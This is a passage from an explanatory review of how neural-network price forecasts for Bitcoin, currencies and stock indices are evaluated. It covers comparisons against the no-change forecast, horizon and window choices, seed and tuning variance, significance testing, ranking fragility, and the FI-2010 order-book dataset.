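The pooled error is 1.58 times the one-hour error at a horizon of 4 hours and 3.54 times at 24 hours. The ratio of the two is √5, so the error of the no-change forecast should rise by 123.6 percent. The networks in the 918-run study by Saidd show these increases from 4 to 24 hours, in percent:

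| Model | Bitcoin | Euro/dollar | Dow Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change on a random walk (calculated) | 123.6 | 123.6 | 123.6 |
| ModernTCN | 121.1 | 121.4 | 121.7 |
| PatchTST | 121.5 | 124.9 | 123.2 |
| iTransformer | 122.1 | 121.0 | 124.3 |
| TimeXer | 116.6 | 116.7 | 118.1 |
| DLinear | 113.0 | 118.5 | 130.1 |
| N-HiTS | 85.3 | 107.4 | 59.7 |
| TimesNet | 131.9 | 110.3 | 169.1 |
| Autoformer | 107.8 | 120.3 | 155.6 |
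| LSTM | 35.5 | 102.6 | 33.8 |

The three best-ranked networks are within three points of the random-walk value in all three markets, although Bitcoin is about seven times as volatile as the euro. This suggests the networks' forecasts stay close to the last price.

ModernTCN's increases are slightly below 123.6 percent, but this doesn't indicate skill, because real hourly returns aren't quite independent. If consecutive returns have a correlation of r and returns further apart have none, the pooled variance becomes s²[(h+1)/2 + (h−1)r]. With the correlations that Saidd measured over the whole sample, the no-change error should rise by 120.3 percent for Bitcoin, 122.9 percent for the euro and 122.7 percent for the Dow Jones. ModernTCN's error rises more than this for Bitcoin and less for the euro and the Dow Jones, with a difference of at most 1.5 percentage points.

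The increases still don't prove that ModernTCN is no better than the no-change forecast, because they would be the same if its RMSE were a fixed percentage above or below the no-change RMSE at both horizons. Settling the question requires the no-change RMSE for the same test hours, which can be computed with a few lines of code and no training.

A small percentage increase in error between horizons doesn't necessarily mean that a model handles the longer one well either. Saidd suggests that the N-HiTS design transfers well across horizons, because its Bitcoin error rises by only 85.3 percent between 4 and 24 hours. If ModernTCN's error is roughly the unavoidable part, the error N-HiTS adds is the square root of the difference between the two models' squared errors. That is √(930.5² − 731.6²), or about 575 tether, at 4 hours and about 598 at 24 hours. The added error is nearly the same at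 both horizons, but it is a smaller share of the total at 24 hours because the unavoidable error more than doubles. On the Dow Jones, the added error fell from about 114 points to 57, so N-HiTS did improve there.

The same effect may explain a result in *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026). None of its machine-learning models beat the no-change forecast of the price level at any of four horizons, but the gap narrowed as the horizon grew. The paper links this to weaker persistence in the exchange rate over longer horizons. A fixed extra error would also narrow the gap, even if the model had learned nothing about the longer horizon. For example, a model that adds an error of 0.3s at every horizon is 4.4 percent worse than no change one step ahead and 0.2 percent worse 24 steps ahead.

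### How a larger error can be the better result

In the S&P 500 test by Sitaula and Opitz, the no-change forecast had a one-day RMSE of 53.16 points, and the best network had 53.97. Suppose another study forecast the index five days ahead over the same period and reported an RMSE of 115 (an invented figure). If the index behaved like a random walk, the no-change forecast would have a five-day RMSE of 53.16 × √5, or about 119.

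| Forecast | RMSE | No-change RMSE | Theil's U |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day ahead | 53.97 | 53.16 | 1.02 |
| Five days ahead, fifth day only | 115 | 118.9 | 0.97 |
| Five days ahead, days one to five pooled | 115 | 92.1 | 1.25 |

The five-day error of 115 points is more than twice the one-day error, but if it covers only the fifth day, the five-day model beats a no-change forecast and the one-day model doesn't. If it pools all five days, the five-day model is much worse than the one-day model.

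Papers differ in whether they score only the last step of the horizon or every step up to it. Zhang and colleagues define price forecasting as estimating a single future value H steps ahead. Saidd doesn't state whether his RMSE formula pools all the hours of the horizon. His tables suggest that it does, because the increases they show are smaller than the 145 percent rise expected on a random walk for the error in the last hour alone.

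A pooled score mostly reflects errors at the later steps. On a random walk, hours 13 to 24 produce 74 percent of the squared error in a pooled 24-hour score, and the first four hours produce 3 percent. If a network cut the squared error in the first four hours by 10 percent, its four-hour RMSE would fall by 5.1 percent but its 24-hour RMSE by only 0.17 percent. The 24-hour score would therefore hardly show any short-lived pattern the network had found.

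### Other differences between forecasts with the same horizon

A horizon given in steps is hard to interpret without the length of a step. Twenty-four hourly steps cover one day for Bitcoin, but nearly four trading days for a share with prices only from the 6.5-hour US session, and some of the share's steps also include overnight news. Some studies of high-frequency trading measure steps in trades or order-book changes instead of minutes, so the same number of steps takes less time in a busy market.

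The forecasting method also affects how errors grow with the horizon. In a recursive model, which feeds its own forecasts back in, a small bias grows in proportion to h, while the random error grows only in proportion to √h. If the one-step forecast is too high by 2 percent of s, the bias adds 0.04 percent to the squared error at step 1 and about 1 percent at step 24. Saidd calls his method direct forecasting, but he defines a direct model as having an independent output for each step, and his networks better fit his description of a multi-output model.

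Studies can also differ in which forecast steps they train models on. *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (2026) compared training on all steps with training only on the farthest one. When trained only on the farthest step, N-BEATS, a stack of fully connected layers, still forecast the nearer steps about as well as a model trained for one day ahead. The LSTM and a temporal convolutional network had larger errors, and PatchTST, which had done well in the other tests, deteriorated faster. Researchers training on financial data face the same choice, although prices of used electronics are not market prices.

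The look-back window often changes along with the horizon. In the 918-run study it grows from 24 to 96 hours, which makes PatchTST a rather different model. PatchTST is designed to apply attention between patches, but for cryptocurrencies at the four-hour horizon, tuning selected patches of 24 hours, the length of the whole input. That left only one patch, or two if the code pads the end of the window. The 24-hour configuration that Saidd lists has at least 19 overlapping patches. At four hours, PatchTST still had the lowest Bitcoin error of all nine networks, which suggests that attention between patches contributed little there. *FinTSBridge* gives its models 512 steps of history at every horizon, so its comparisons across horizons don't have this problem.

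A longer input window can help or hurt. *Retrieval Mechanisms Surpass Long-Context Scaling in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) lengthened PatchTST's window from 720 to 3,000 steps. The model's normalised squared error rose by 277 percent on the Exchange-Rate dataset, from 0.093 to 0.350, and by 68 and 73 percent on two datasets from electricity transformers. The paper attributes the larger increase on Exchange-Rate to the randomness of exchange rates, but part of it may come from the shortness of the series. If the usual 70 percent of the 7,588 days go to training, a 3,000-day window leaves about half as many training examples as a 720-day window.

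Models also differ in how much they gain from more history. In experiments on general benchmark data, *RI-Loss* (2025) found that DLinear and iTransformer benefited most from longer input windows, and that outdated history can make forecasts worse when the data change over time. The choice of window can therefore change how models rank. Zhang and colleagues describe constructing inputs for price forecasting as highly empirical.

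How often a researcher refits the model matters more at short horizons. A model that forecasts one day ahead can learn from yesterday's outcome, but if it forecasts 126 trading days ahead, its newest training example with a known outcome starts about half a year ago. Saidd lists the lack of rolling retraining among his study's limitations.

### Overlapping test windows

Moving a test window forward one step at a time produces many forecasts from little data. Saidd's 24-hour test has about 4,500 windows per asset, but neighbouring windows share 23 of their 24 hours. Only about 187 windows fit into the test period without overlapping, compared with about 1,125 at the four-hour horizon. Significance tests must account for this overlap, or they will count the same price moves repeatedly as new evidence.

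Differing horizons are a severe problem for exchange rates because researchers have borrowed horizons from other fields. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, trace the standard horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps to Informer, whose test procedure became the norm for electricity and weather data. These horizons cover four days to a month of hourly data, but 720 steps of daily exchange rates cover nearly three years of trading days.

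It isn't clear that the steps in Exchange-Rate are trading days. Many papers date the series from 1990 to 2016, but *FinTSBridge* gives an end date of October 2010. The series has 7,588 steps, and 7,588 consecutive calendar days starting on 1 January 1990 end on 10 October 2010. If the earlier end date is right, the series would include weekends, and 720 steps would cover about two years.

*FinTSBridge* compares three models with the no-change forecast on this dataset. The table below shows their normalised mean squared errors and adds the number of test windows, calculated from the size of the test set, and how many of them fit without overlapping.

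| Horizon (steps) | Test windows | Without overlap | No change | iTransformer | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1,422 | 15 | 0.081 | 0.086 | 0.088 | 0.148 |
| 192 | 1,326 | 7 | 0.167 | 0.177 | 0.176 | 0.271 |
| 336 | 1,182 | 4 | 0.306 | 0.331 | 0.313 | 0.460 |
| 720 | 798 | 2 | 0.810 | 0.847 | 0.839 | 1.195 |

The no-change forecast has the lowest error at every horizon. Many papers average the four horizons into one score. For the no-change forecast, 59 percent of that score comes from the 720-step result, which depends on two separate stretches of time. The eight exchange rates provide less evidence than eight independent series would, since currencies tend to move together against the dollar.

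At 720 steps, the comparison also depends on the look-back window. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* reports an error of 0.643 for DLinear, well below the no-change forecast's, while *FinTSBridge* reports 0.839, slightly above it. The most likely reason is that the original test used 336 days of history for DLinear, while later comparisons usually use 96. The papers also report different errors for the no-change forecast (0.823 and 0.810), which has no settings and needs no training, so they must have scored different windows or scaled the data differently.

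Leaving out the no-change forecast is especially misleading at long horizons. *Lightweight and Data-Efficient Multivariate Time Series Forecasting using Residual-Stacked Gaussian (RS-GLinear) Architecture* (2025) reports much lower error on exchange rates than Autoformer, Informer and two other Transformers. But its error at 720 steps is 0.9445, about 17 percent higher than the no-change forecast's 0.810. The two figures come from different papers, but both use the standard dataset, and a small difference in scaling wouldn't close the gap.

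*FinTSBridge* replaces the inherited horizons with 5, 21, 63 and 126 steps, which on daily data are roughly a trading week, month, quarter and half-year. It argues that financial series have a shorter memory, and that accurate long-term forecasts would mean a lasting opportunity for profit, which other investors would soon remove. This is too strong for stocks, whose broad price movements over three to five years are partly predictable. But that predictability rests mainly on how expensive stocks are relative to dividends or earnings, information that a model trained only on past prices isn't given. A better objection to long horizons is that they leave few separate test periods, which is true whether or not long-term prices are predictable.

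### Do rankings hold across horizons?

Saidd provides the best evidence that the same models do best at every horizon, which would at least let readers carry a ranking from one study to another. He ranked the nine networks at each of two horizons and calculated the correlation between the two rankings for each asset. The correlation ranges from 0.68 for the cryptocurrency ADA to 1.00 for the euro, and is statistically significant for all twelve assets. ModernTCN and PatchTST take the first two places at both horizons on Bitcoin, the euro and the Dow Jones.

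Much of this agreement comes from the weak networks, which rank near the bottom at both horizons. Without the three lowest-ranked networks overall (TimesNet, Autoformer and the LSTM), the rank correlation falls from 0.92 to 0.77 on Bitcoin and from 0.87 to 0.60 on the Dow Jones, but stays at 1.00 on the euro. On the Dow Jones, N-HiTS rises from sixth to third between the two horizons, and iTransformer falls from third to fifth. Both horizons use the same test period, so the correlations don't measure whether the ranking would hold in another year.

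The effect is stronger in the global stock index data of *FinTSBridge*. PatchTST has the lowest squared error of 16 methods at five days but comes seventh at 126 days, just behind the no-change forecast. The rank correlation between the two horizons is still 0.86 across all 16 methods, because models such as the original Transformer and Informer do badly at both. The correlation is only 0.12 among the eight best methods, which are the same at both horizons. These scores cover trading volumes as well as prices, so they don't measure how well the models forecast the indices alone.

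Other studies have found that the best model changes with the horizon. In *Explaining Exchange Rate Forecasts with Macroeconomic Fundamentals Using Interpretive Machine Learning* (2023), LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, was best at five days, ridge regression (a linear method) at five weeks, and XGBoost, another tree method, at ten steps. The period also mattered, as a different tree method was best at every horizon in the data for 2014 to 2016. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto cite Brigato and colleagues, who similarly found that no model was consistently best across datasets and horizons in general forecasting data.

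The length of a time step can also change how models rank. On hourly euro data, Saidd ranks PatchTST above the linear model DLinear at both horizons. *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series* (2026) tested PatchTST on the same currency pair with 30-second data and a horizon of 15 minutes. It used 1,159 non-overlapping forecast windows, one per daily session. PatchTST had a larger error than a simple linear benchmark in about 94 percent of the windows, and larger networks did even worse in preliminary tests. The two studies use different linear models and training set-ups, so the step length may not be the only reason their rankings differ.

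The most extreme reversal comes from retail sales. The M5 competition asked for forecasts of sales over 28 days, and *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021) ranked the methods separately on the first and last 14 days. On one error measure that weights products by price, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.14, even with more than 40,000 series. The last 14 days are both a longer horizon and a different period, so it is unclear which of the two changed the ranking. Separating them would require forecasts at both horizons for several test periods.

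## How many training runs and how much test data does a ranking need?

A published ranking of networks is an estimate that could change with other seeds, another round of tuning, a different test period or different assets. Saidd's ranking of nine networks rests on three seeds, one test period, twelve assets and one five-trial tuning search for each combination of network, asset class and horizon. Extra training runs reduce only the uncertainty from the seeds. Extra test data are harder to get, because each market has only one history.

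### Reporting the best of many runs

Suppose a researcher trains the same network N times, and the test errors follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The lowest of the N errors is then, on average,

m − c(N) × s

where c(N) is about 0.85 for 3 runs, 1.54 for 10, 2.04 for 30 and 2.51 for 100. In the S&P 500 audit by Sitaula and Opitz, the best single-layer LSTM had a mean RMSE of 54.06 points over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.56. The no-change forecast had 53.16.

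| Runs | Expected lowest RMSE | Compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.06 | +0.90 |
| 3 | 53.59 | +0.43 |
| 10 | 53.20 | +0.04 |
| 30 | 52.92 | −0.24 |
| 100 | 52.66 | −0.50 |

On these figures, a researcher who reports only the best of 30 runs can expect to beat the no-change forecast with a network that is on average 1.7 percent worse. A single run would beat that forecast about once in 19 attempts.

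In the audit, Sitaula and Opitz trained six sizes of single-layer recurrent network 30 times each. The best of the 180 runs scored 52.99, slightly better than the no-change forecast (lower is better), but the averages for the six sizes ranged from 56.16 to 58.79. They report the best score but rightly give it no weight.

The normal distribution fits the scores of unstable networks poorly. The single-layer recurrent network with 150 units had a mean of 58.79 and a standard deviation of 7.06. A normal distribution would put the best of its 30 runs at about 44, yet none of the 180 runs scored below 52.99. When the target is nearly unpredictable, a failed run can score far worse than the average, but a good run can score only slightly better. If 29 runs had scored 57.5 and one had scored 96.2, the mean and standard deviation would match the published ones. The one failed run would then have raised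 the mean by 1.3 points, more than the gap between most networks in the audit, while the median would have stayed at 57.5.

Researchers can legitimately keep the best of several training runs if they choose it by validation error and then report its test error, whatever it is. Choosing the run by its test error biases the reported result. *Risk forecasting using Long Short-Term Memory Mixture Density Networks* (2025), a thesis on forecasting financial losses, trains from three seeds and picks the best result. If that choice is based on test error, it lowers the reported error by about 0.85 standard deviations across seeds, on average.

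Selecting the best seed can also change which model wins. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compared five leading forecasting models on 14 datasets from energy, transport, health, the environment and the economy: DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeXer and TimeMixer (a network of fully connected layers that combines several time scales). They trained each tuned model with three seeds and published both the mean and the best result. iTransformer ranked first by mean absolute error on the three-seed averages, but TimeMixer ranked first on the best seeds.

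Results on Exchange-Rate, the dataset of eight currencies, can vary more between seeds than between models. TimeXer had a lower average squared error than iTransformer (0.697 against 0.700), but iTransformer had the lower error on the best seeds (0.662 against 0.667). The two averages differed by 0.3 percent, while TimeXer's average was 4.6 percent above its own best result and iTransformer's was 5.6 percent above. TimeMixer's average squared error was 33,705 and its best result was 1.40, so at least one of its runs must have failed completely.

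### What a small seed share means

Saidd concludes that three seeds are enough because the seed accounts for at most 0.04 percent of the variation in errors in any version of his variance decomposition. Architecture accounts for 99.90 percent of the raw variance, but differences in scale and the LSTM's failures inflate that share. It falls to 48.32 percent when he standardises the errors within each combination of asset and horizon, and is 68.33 percent when he also leaves out the LSTM. On Bitcoin at four hours, removing the LSTM reduces the variance between the models' average errors by 99.5 percent.

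The seed's share has a different problem, which remains after standardising. It doesn't measure how much one network's error changes from run to run. An invented example with three networks shows why:

| Network | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| C (fails to train) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean | 40.3 | 40.3 | 40.3 | 40.3 |

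The decomposition calculates the seed's share from the averages in the bottom row. They are identical, so the seed's share is zero, and architecture accounts for more than 99.9 percent of the variance. Yet A beats B with the first two seeds and loses to it with the third. If the researcher drops network C, architecture's share falls to 27 percent and the seed's share is still zero. The other 73 percent is variation between runs of the same network, which the decomposition counts in the remainder.

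Saidd's seeds work the same way. Seed 123 determines the starting weights of nine networks with different structures, and there is no reason to expect it to lower the error of all nine. The seed's share of the variation would therefore be close to zero even if each network's error varied a lot between runs.

His results for single assets are more informative. Within one asset and horizon, the remaining variance is only the variation between runs that is specific to each network. On the euro at four hours, architecture accounts for 97.44 percent of the variance and the seed for 0.35 percent, which leaves 2.21 percent. These shares and the average errors imply that two runs of the same network typically differ from their mean by about 0.00011. The top two networks, ModernTCN and PatchTST, are about 0.00001 apart.

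On Bitcoin at four hours, the same calculation with one of Saidd's reliability statistics gives a spread of about 141 tether, while the top two networks are 0.58 apart. But both spreads are pooled over all nine networks, and the weakest networks probably contribute most. The LSTM alone would account for the whole 141 if its runs had a standard deviation of about 420, or 5 percent of its error. ModernTCN's spread could be far smaller. Saidd shows each network's spread only in charts, but he released the error of every run, so a reader could calculate the spreads without training anything.

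### How many runs a given gap needs

Let s be the standard deviation between runs and g the true gap between two networks' average errors. The difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of s√(2/n). To have an 80 percent chance of finding the gap significant at the 5 percent level, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

n ≈ 16 (s/g)²

for each network. Among the best configurations in the Sitaula and Opitz audit, the three-layer recurrent network had a standard deviation of 0.57 percent of its error, and the single-layer LSTM had 1.04 percent. With those two values, the formula gives:

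| True gap in error | Runs per network, s = 0.57% | Runs per network, s = 1.04% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 17 |
| 0.5% | 20 | 70 |
| 0.2% | 130 | 430 |
| 0.08% | 800 | 2,700 |

The formula is too optimistic when n is very small, because the researcher must also estimate s from those few runs. With three runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for s extends from about half the estimate to about six times it.

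Three seeds are plenty when the gap between models is large. On Bitcoin at four hours, Autoformer's error is 76 percent higher than ModernTCN's, and no plausible variation between seeds would reverse that ranking. But three seeds could confirm PatchTST's 0.08 percent lead over ModernTCN only if the standard deviation of each network's error across seeds were below roughly 0.03 percent.

Even 30 runs can be too few to rank two models. In the audit, the three-layer recurrent network and the LSTM averaged 53.97 and 54.06, a gap of 0.09 points with a standard error of 0.12. Sitaula and Opitz call the recurrent network the best-performing architecture, but their runs don't show that it is better than the LSTM. They don't recommend it for real forecasting because it doesn't beat a forecast of no change.

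Training runs that use the same random seed can still produce very different results. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to train networks to divide money among investments. Across repeated runs of one configuration with the same seed on the same device, the excess return in the test period ranged from −83.1 to +306.7 percent. That range was 70 percent as wide as the range across 100 different seeds. The starting weights were identical to the last bit, but the graphics processor could add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting tiny differences could grow over 1,200 rounds of training.

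Forecast errors are likely to vary less than these returns, because an investment strategy compounds its gains and losses, but the same mechanism applies to both. Saidd fixed every random seed but did not turn on the software's fully deterministic mode, and he acknowledges that small rounding differences may remain.

### Tuning budgets

Tuning adds uncertainty that doesn't show up in repeated runs with fixed settings. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured this uncertainty on five tasks in image recognition, language and biology. They retrained each model 200 times for each source of randomness while holding the others fixed, and they repeated the tuning 20 times with up to 200 trials. The choice of data caused the most variation. Starting weights caused less than half as much, and repeated tuning about as much as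 starting weights.

They also worked out what happens when a researcher tunes once and then trains k times with the resulting settings. All k runs share whatever luck the tuning had, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation is ρ and one run has a variance of σ², the variance of their average is

σ²/k + ρσ²(k − 1)/k

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρσ². With a correlation of 0.5, the average of a thousand runs is no more precise than the average of two runs with separate tuning. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the starting weights, the average of 100 runs was about as precise as the average of two complete repetitions, even in the most favourable task. Varying the data and the other sources of randomness as well, with the tuning still fixed, gave much more precise averages in most tasks. This took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070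 hours for repeating the tuning every time.

Their simulations also show that a single run is unreliable. Running each algorithm once and requiring a gap as large as a typical published improvement found a false improvement in about 10 percent of cases and missed a real one in about 75 percent. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold cut false discoveries to below 5 percent but missed about 90 percent of real improvements, because most were smaller than the threshold. The best method they tested counted how often one algorithm beat the other across paired runs and required it to win at least 75 percent of the time. This method had a false discovery rate of about 5 percent and missed about 30 percent of real improvements.

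Saidd writes that seed variance is even smaller in financial forecasting than in the work of Bouthillier and colleagues, but the two figures measure different things. Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much one model's score changes between runs, while that variation mostly cancels out in Saidd's share. They also didn't study forecasting tasks, and their method of resampling the data doesn't carry over directly to time series, where the order matters.

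If a researcher tries n settings at random, the chance that at least one is among the best 5 percent of all settings is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 23 percent for Saidd's 5 trials and 87 percent for the 40 that Brigato and colleagues used.

Saidd's results give little sign that this small budget of five trials put models with many settings at a disadvantage. The settings he lists combine into 8 variants for TimesNet, 12 for PatchTST, 100 for ModernTCN and 160 for Autoformer. TimesNet finished seventh with the fewest variants, and ModernTCN finished first with the second most. Across all nine networks, the rank correlation between the number of listed variants and the final position is about −0.05. Five trials may still have been too few for individual networks, such as the LSTM.

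Differences in tuning can also look like effects of architecture. In their audit, Sitaula and Opitz tried 27 combinations of optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and batch size for each network. The deeper recurrent networks had a lower average RMSE than the single-layer ones, 55.1 against 57.0, and Sitaula and Opitz see a small benefit from depth when it is combined with cautious settings. But all six deeper networks ended up with a learning rate of 0.001, and all six single-layer networks with 0.01 or 0.1, so the data can't separate the effect of depth from that of the learning rate.

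The LSTM results suggest that the learning rate matters. The eight LSTMs with a rate of 0.001 had an average RMSE of 55.1, compared with 56.4 for the four with a rate of 0.1. The search could have chosen 0.001 for every network, but in several cases it used the validation data to choose a rate that did worse on the test data.

More trials don't solve this if the validation period differs from the test period. On Exchange-Rate, Brigato and colleagues ran 40 trials per search, and DLinear and iTransformer had squared errors of 0.775 and 0.700, averaged over four horizons. In the *FinTSBridge* results for the same dataset, these models average about 0.35 and 0.36, and the no-change forecast averages 0.34. Different test windows or scaling may explain part of the gap, but small differences in either would not double the error.

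A likelier reason is the look-back window. Brigato and colleagues searched over windows of up to 512 steps, and longer windows have hurt other models on this dataset. A long window that happened to suit the validation years could easily do poorly in the test years.

### How much test data it takes to detect a difference

The Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995, is the standard way to check whether a difference between two forecasts could be chance. For each time step, the researcher subtracts one forecast's loss from the other's, usually with squared errors:

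d(t) = e₁(t)² − e₂(t)²

The test statistic is the average of these differences divided by its standard error. A value beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5 percent level. If forecasts look h steps ahead, neighbouring errors share some of the same price changes, so the standard error must include the correlations between differences up to h − 1 steps apart. A correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold then multiplies the statistic by

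√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T]

for T forecasts. With the 966 one-day forecasts in the audit, the factor is 0.9995 and makes no difference. With 100 overlapping forecasts 20 steps ahead, it is 0.80.

In the audit, the average forecast of ten recurrent networks differed from the no-change forecast by +58.5 squared points in mean squared error, with a statistic of +1.15. This implies a standard error of about 51 squared points. The no-change forecast's mean squared error was about 2,826.

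The same test shows why more runs can't replace more test data. Over 30 runs, the recurrent network was on average 0.81 points worse than the no-change forecast, with a standard error across seeds of only 0.06. That is enough to conclude that the network was worse on average for those 966 days. The Diebold–Mariano test is used to judge whether the difference would hold on other days of the same kind, and the evidence for that is weak.

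A short calculation gives the amount of test data needed. Suppose a model's return forecasts have exactly the right size and achieve an out-of-sample R² against the no-change forecast. The expected value of the Diebold–Mariano statistic for one-step forecasts is then about ½√(T × R²). Setting it to 2 gives

T ≈ 16 / R²

| True R² against no change | Forecasts needed | Daily data | Hourly Bitcoin data |
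|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | 1.6 years | 17 days |
| 1% | 1,600 | 6 years | 67 days |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 16 years | 5.5 months |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 63 years | 1.8 years |

These amounts of data give only an even chance of a significant result, and an 80 percent chance takes about twice as much data. The calculation also assumes that the pattern stays the same throughout the test period, which is unlikely over 16 years and even less likely over 63. A four-year test set of daily data can therefore confirm only gains that would be unusually large for stock returns. Hourly data reach the required number of observations sooner, but only if the model has the same R² at the hourly scale.

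Saidd applies the Diebold–Mariano test to pairs of networks at the 24-hour horizon. On Bitcoin, ModernTCN and PatchTST don't differ significantly (p = 0.453). On the euro, the statistic is −10.17 in ModernTCN's favour (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁴). PatchTST's error is 1.8 percent higher than ModernTCN's on the euro and 0.1 percent higher on Bitcoin. This larger gap is a simpler explanation for the contrast than the euro's lower noise, which Saidd cites.

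Even so, a statistic of −10.17 is surprisingly large. Saidd's description of the tests includes no adjustment for the overlap between neighbouring test windows, which share 23 of their 24 hours. If none was made, the statistic could be too large by a factor of up to √24, or about 4.9. Dividing by 4.9 gives about −2.1, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 before any correction for the number of comparisons.

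The test also compares two particular sets of forecasts. Retraining both networks with new seeds could change the result, so a significant difference between one pair of runs doesn't establish that one architecture is better.

### Testing many pairs at once

Nine networks form 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good and the tests were independent, there would be an 84 percent chance that at least one pair differed significantly at the 5 percent level. The Bonferroni correction limits this chance to 5 percent by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0014 for 36 pairs. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

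Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin tested pretrained models on five US stocks, and two of their ten tests against a forecast of zero had a p-value of 0.042. Holm's method, which corrects for running multiple tests, requires the smallest of ten p-values to be below 0.005, so neither gain would remain significant.

Saidd compares pairs of networks using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test with Holm's method. The test ranks the differences between two networks by size across combinations of asset and horizon, then checks whether the wins outweigh the losses. Over all 24 combinations, 33 of the 36 pairs differ significantly, but none do within a single asset class. Each class has only eight combinations, so even if one network wins every time, the p-value can't fall below 2/2⁸, or 0.0078, and the threshold is 0.0014. A pair would need at least 11 combinations to get below the threshold. Saidd notes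 this limit.

Saidd's diagram also shows the critical difference from the Nemenyi test, which is less decisive on the same ranks. The test treats two networks as different only if their average ranks are at least 2.451 apart. By that standard, 23 of the 36 pairs differ, and ModernTCN is not significantly better than third-placed iTransformer. Saidd prefers the Wilcoxon test because it has more power.

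The Wilcoxon test ranks differences by size, which may bring back the problem of units. The LSTM and Autoformer have nearly the same average rank (7.96 and 7.83), yet the test shows a significant difference between them. It shows none between DLinear and N-HiTS, whose average ranks are further apart. This would make sense if Saidd ran the test on raw errors, because the LSTM's large errors on Bitcoin and the stock indices would then count for more than its smaller advantages on lower-priced assets.

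Both tests also treat the 24 combinations as independent, but they are not. The two horizons for each asset cover almost the same test hours. The S&P 500, the Dow Jones and the Nasdaq 100 contain many of the same companies, and three of the four currency pairs are quoted in dollars, so a rise in the dollar moves all three the same way. The four assets in a class also share one set of tuned settings, so a lucky tuning trial on Bitcoin helps the same network on Ether.

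If the differences between two networks have an average correlation of r across n cases, their average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent cases. With 24 cases and a correlation of 0.1, this is about 7, and with 0.3 it is 3. Saidd doesn't report the correlation, but even 0.1 would leave fewer than the 11 cases that a perfect record needs to pass the corrected threshold. The p-values in his global comparison are therefore too small, although the large gaps between the top and bottom of the table would probably survive any reasonable correction.

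### How the choice of assets decides the winner

Saidd checked whether the ranking depends on the three assets he had also used for tuning. The models' average ranks on those three and on the other nine have a correlation of 0.996, and ModernTCN and PatchTST lead in both groups. This is good evidence that reusing the tuning assets had little effect on the ranking.

A ranking can also depend on which assets the benchmark includes. N-HiTS ranks sixth in the full table, but a study restricted to cryptocurrencies could present it as a joint winner with ModernTCN, because each has the lowest error in three of the eight cases.

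Brigato and colleagues tested this kind of fragility on general forecasting data. They compared four models by their average squared error over all 14 datasets, excluding TimeMixer because it failed on Exchange-Rate. iTransformer seemed clearly best, with an average error of 0.57 against 0.71 for TimeXer, the next best. Nearly all of that lead came from MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings on which iTransformer's error was less than half that of its rivals. Without that dataset, the four averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.51.

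Which model ranked first also depended on the forecast horizons included. On six datasets including Exchange-Rate, Brigato and colleagues removed one of the four usual horizons at a time. TimeXer had the lowest average error when either the 96-step or the 192-step horizon was removed, DLinear when the 336-step horizon was removed, and iTransformer when the 720-step horizon was removed.

The five models had almost the same average rank over all 14 datasets, from 2.93 to 3.21 by squared error. If they were equally good, each would have an average rank of 3. The papers that introduced these models reported much clearer wins. By squared error, PatchTST won 87.5 percent of comparisons in its own paper, and TimeXer won 85.7 percent in its own.

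Grouping similar datasets can also change a model's share of wins. iTransformer won 33.3 percent of the comparisons in its original paper when each dataset and horizon counted separately. The figure rose to 71.4 percent when its developers averaged the results over the horizons and over four closely related electricity datasets. Brigato et al. (2026) extended the comparison to eight models and about 5,000 trained networks in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, and again found that slight changes to the set-up changed the conclusions.

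## What happens when published models are retrained or given new data?

When other researchers retrain published price-forecasting networks, they often fail to reach the published scores, and most of the differences between models shrink on newer data. Few teams have tried this. The largest attempt, *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction* (2023), covers very short-term movements in share prices. Prata, Masi and colleagues retrained fifteen neural networks on the dataset used in the original papers, then trained them again on newer share data.

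### The order-book dataset FI-2010

An exchange keeps a limit order book for every share, listing the outstanding offers to buy and sell with their prices and volumes. The mid-price is the average of the highest buying offer and the lowest selling offer. Order-book data are expensive, so researchers have relied heavily on FI-2010, a free dataset proposed in 2017. It covers five Finnish companies (Kesko, Outokumpu, Sampo, Rautaruukki and Wärtsilä) over ten trading days, from 1 to 14 June 2010. It has one snapshot for every ten market events, such as new orders or cancellations. Each of the roughly 394,000 snapshots contains 40 numbers: the ten best prices on each side and the volume at each price.

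The models don't forecast a price. They sort each snapshot into one of three classes, according to the average mid-price m over the next k snapshots:

a(t) = [m(t+1) + … + m(t+k)] / k

The class is "up" if the average a(t) is above the mid-price m(t) × (1 + θ), "down" if it is below m(t) × (1 − θ), and "stable" otherwise. In a hypothetical example with a mid-price of 20 euros and a θ of 0.1 percent, the class is "up" if the average is above 20.02 euros. The same θ applies to all five companies, so a share whose price moves little gets mostly "stable" labels and a volatile one gets few.

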